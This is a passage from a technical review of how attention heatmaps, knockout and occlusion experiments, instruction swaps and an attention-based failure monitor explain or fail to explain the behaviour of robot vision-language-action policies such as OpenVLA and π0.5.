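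Shi and colleagues describe knockout as a test of what a model needs under one intervention. It doesn't establish what information is sufficient for an action, and the failures it causes may differ from those in ordinary use. They leave tests that restore information, instead of blocking it, to future work. Their controls do show that the harm from knockout depends on what it blocks. Averaged over the four groups, blocking the instruction's words lowered π0.5's performance by 1.3 points, and blocking a line break lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4.

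### What the heatmaps would have suggested

Shi and colleagues also measured where in the image attention fell during LIBERO-10 episodes, using the simulator's record of where the robot and the task's objects were. The table shows these measurements beside the average success rates from the knockout experiments.

| Measurement | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest patch is on the robot or a task object | 96% | 63% |
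| Share of image attention on the robot and task objects | 59% | 63% |
| Success before and after blocking images | 70.5% → 23.4% | 96.9% → 1.0% |
| Success before and after blocking text | 70.5% → 0% | 96.9% → 83.1% |

In the knockout results for the Goal, Spatial and Object tasks, π0.5 depends more than OpenVLA on attending to the image while it generates actions. Someone who saw only the heatmaps would probably have concluded the opposite, because OpenVLA's brightest spot was nearly always in a sensible place, and might have blamed π0.5's failures on poor visual focus. However, the heatmaps come from LIBERO-10, where both models almost always fail without attention to the image.

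In all four groups, the models differ greatly in how much they depend on the text, but these heatmaps could not have shown this because they compare image patches only with one another. Suppose one model gives 90% of its attention to the text, 8% to a mug and 2% to the rest of the image, while another gives 10%, 72% and 18%. In both heatmaps, the mug would have 80% of the attention on the image.

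Shi and colleagues interpret the heatmaps as consistent with the knockouts. They think π0.5 spreads its attention over the relevant region, as its slightly higher total share there suggests, while OpenVLA concentrates on a few patches. But the shares differ by only 4 points, compared with 33 points for the location of the brightest patch. Without the knockouts, a viewer would have little reason to trust the smaller difference.

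The maps did follow the progress of a task. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot between the first and second halves of the episode. The maps are therefore better candidates for explaining individual actions than ConPE's weights, which hardly change within an episode.

### Hiding objects and changing the instruction

To test whether the policies needed the regions they attended to, Shi and colleagues covered parts of the camera image with either the background colour, which makes a region disappear, or a coarse mosaic, which leaves its rough shape and position visible. The table gives the average fall in success over the four groups of tasks, in percentage points. The baselines come from separate runs, in which π0.5 did worse on LIBERO-10 than in the knockout experiments (75% instead of 93.5%).

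| Hidden region | π0.5, background colour | π0.5, mosaic | OpenVLA, background colour | OpenVLA, mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target objects | 76.5 | 29.2 | 47.8 | 13.9 |
| Gripper | 52.9 | 12.5 | 52.3 | 34.5 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 | 18.6 | 69.4 | 66.9 |

Both policies depend on the region that the heatmaps highlight, but hiding the robot hurt OpenVLA's performance more than hiding the object to be handled. The 96% figure doesn't show this difference because it counts peaks on the robot and peaks on the object together.

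The large differences between the two ways of hiding a region suggest that π0.5 relies mainly on where things are. Painting the gripper black, which preserves its outline, reduced π0.5's performance by only 6.7 points.

Regions that look unimportant in a heatmap can also matter. Blacking out the background lowered π0.5's score by 25 points and OpenVLA's by 30. Part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar appearance of a black background, since using a mosaic instead lowered the scores by only 8 and 3 points.

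Attending to the right object still doesn't show that a policy chose it because of the instruction. Shi and colleagues tested this by changing the objects named in seven LIBERO-10 instructions, but their table of results doesn't name the model:

| Original object | New object | Success with original instruction | Success with new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
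| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
| White mug, yellow and white mug | Red mug, yellow mug | 80% | 70% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |

The last column apparently counts how often the robot completed the original task. If so, a policy that obeyed the new instruction would score 0%. Four of the seven changes raised the score or lowered it by 10 points or less, so the policy often did the original task despite the new instruction. The three large falls show that the wording affects the policy somewhat, but not whether the robot went for the newly named object or just failed to do either task.

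A heatmap with a bright spot on the white mug would look equally convincing whether the policy was following the instruction or repeating a habit from training. By Lipton's rule, the instruction explains why the robot took the white mug rather than the red one only if naming the red one would have changed which mug it took.

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in a broader test. They combined actions and objects from the Goal tasks into 87 new instructions, of which 24 were feasible. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 had succeeded on the ten original tasks, but none completed any of the feasible new ones. In 43 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted a task from its training instead.

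### Reading attention and then blocking it

Researchers can also use attention weights to help decide which connections to block. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* with a policy that, at every step, retrieves a similar moment from a different robot's stored demonstrations and adapts the movement to the robot it controls. One simulated task was to push a T-shaped block to a goal angle. After training on two angles, the policy succeeded in 34.9% of trials at seven new angles, compared with 6.0% for a version without retrieval.

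Park and colleagues divided the average attention in a region by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the region gets average attention. In layer 10, the block in the retrieved images had values above 5. In layer 15, attention shifted to the position that the policy predicted it would reach, which had a value of 3.9 in the current camera image. They concluded that the policy first processes the retrieved plan and then settles on its own version of it. In the policy without retrieval, all values were close to 1.

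They then chose five successful and five failed episodes at each new angle and reran them while blocking attention from the actions to the retrieved material in a single layer. When they blocked layer 10, 21 of the 35 successful episodes still succeeded, and 8 of the 35 failed episodes became successes. When they blocked layer 15, 20 of the successful episodes still succeeded.

The attention therefore seems to help in some episodes and hurt in others. At four of the seven angles, layer 10 attended more strongly to the block in failed episodes than in successful ones. This weakens comparisons like the one in *LaST-R1*, which treat focused attention on the right object as a sign of a better policy.

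Park and colleagues don't report an important control, which is rerunning the same episodes without blocking anything. If the policy's movements vary by chance, some successes would fail on a second attempt and some failures would succeed, even with nothing blocked. The test of layer 15 is also incomplete, because the block covered only the retrieved material and the strongest attention in that layer was to the current camera image.

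### Attention as a warning of failure

Darwish and colleagues use attention to stop a robot before it fails. They weight the attention by gradients, as Grad-CAM does, and calculate each object's share:

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}$$

Here $a_p$ is the share of the attention on image patch $p$, and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch covered by object $o$. If a bowl covers half of a patch that has 0.3 of the attention, the patch adds 0.15 to the bowl's share.

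The monitor tracks the share of attention on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the remaining objects, and the gripper. It compares how these shares change over time with how they change in a successful episode, allowing for differences in speed. If the difference stays above a threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using only successful episodes, aiming to wrongly stop about 5% of them.

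They tested the monitor in simulation on 130 reworded versions of the Goal instructions for each policy. It detected 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful episodes. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds, and the median time to a correct stop was 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the policy. The table compares the monitor's detection rate with those of two other signals under the same stopping rule and at similar false-stop rates.

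| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention monitor | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Attention to the named objects only | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| The robot's movements | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of failed episodes | 67 | 15 | 25 | 11 |

The full monitor works well, although some of the percentages are based on few failures. Attention to the named objects, which people usually look for in a heatmap, is a much weaker signal. Most of the useful information is in how attention moves between the objects and the gripper during the task.

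Attention can predict failure without explaining the robot's action. A warning is useful if failure usually follows it, whatever the reason. In one episode, attention to a plate rose while attention to the bowl and drawer disappeared, and the monitor correctly stopped the robot. The shift in attention may have sent the gripper towards the plate, or the policy may have already chosen the plate and attended to it more as the gripper approached. The warning would be right in either case, but the attention would explain the movement only in the first.

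An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by moving attention from the plate back to the bowl and checking whether the robot changed course. Darwish and colleagues didn't do this. They cite the debate over what attention explains, but test only whether it can be used to detect failures early enough to stop them. In two of the four policies, tracking the robot's movements detected failures at least as well as tracking attention, though a record of movements doesn't explain why the robot made them.

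In most of the failures the monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object, but the robot then failed to grasp it.
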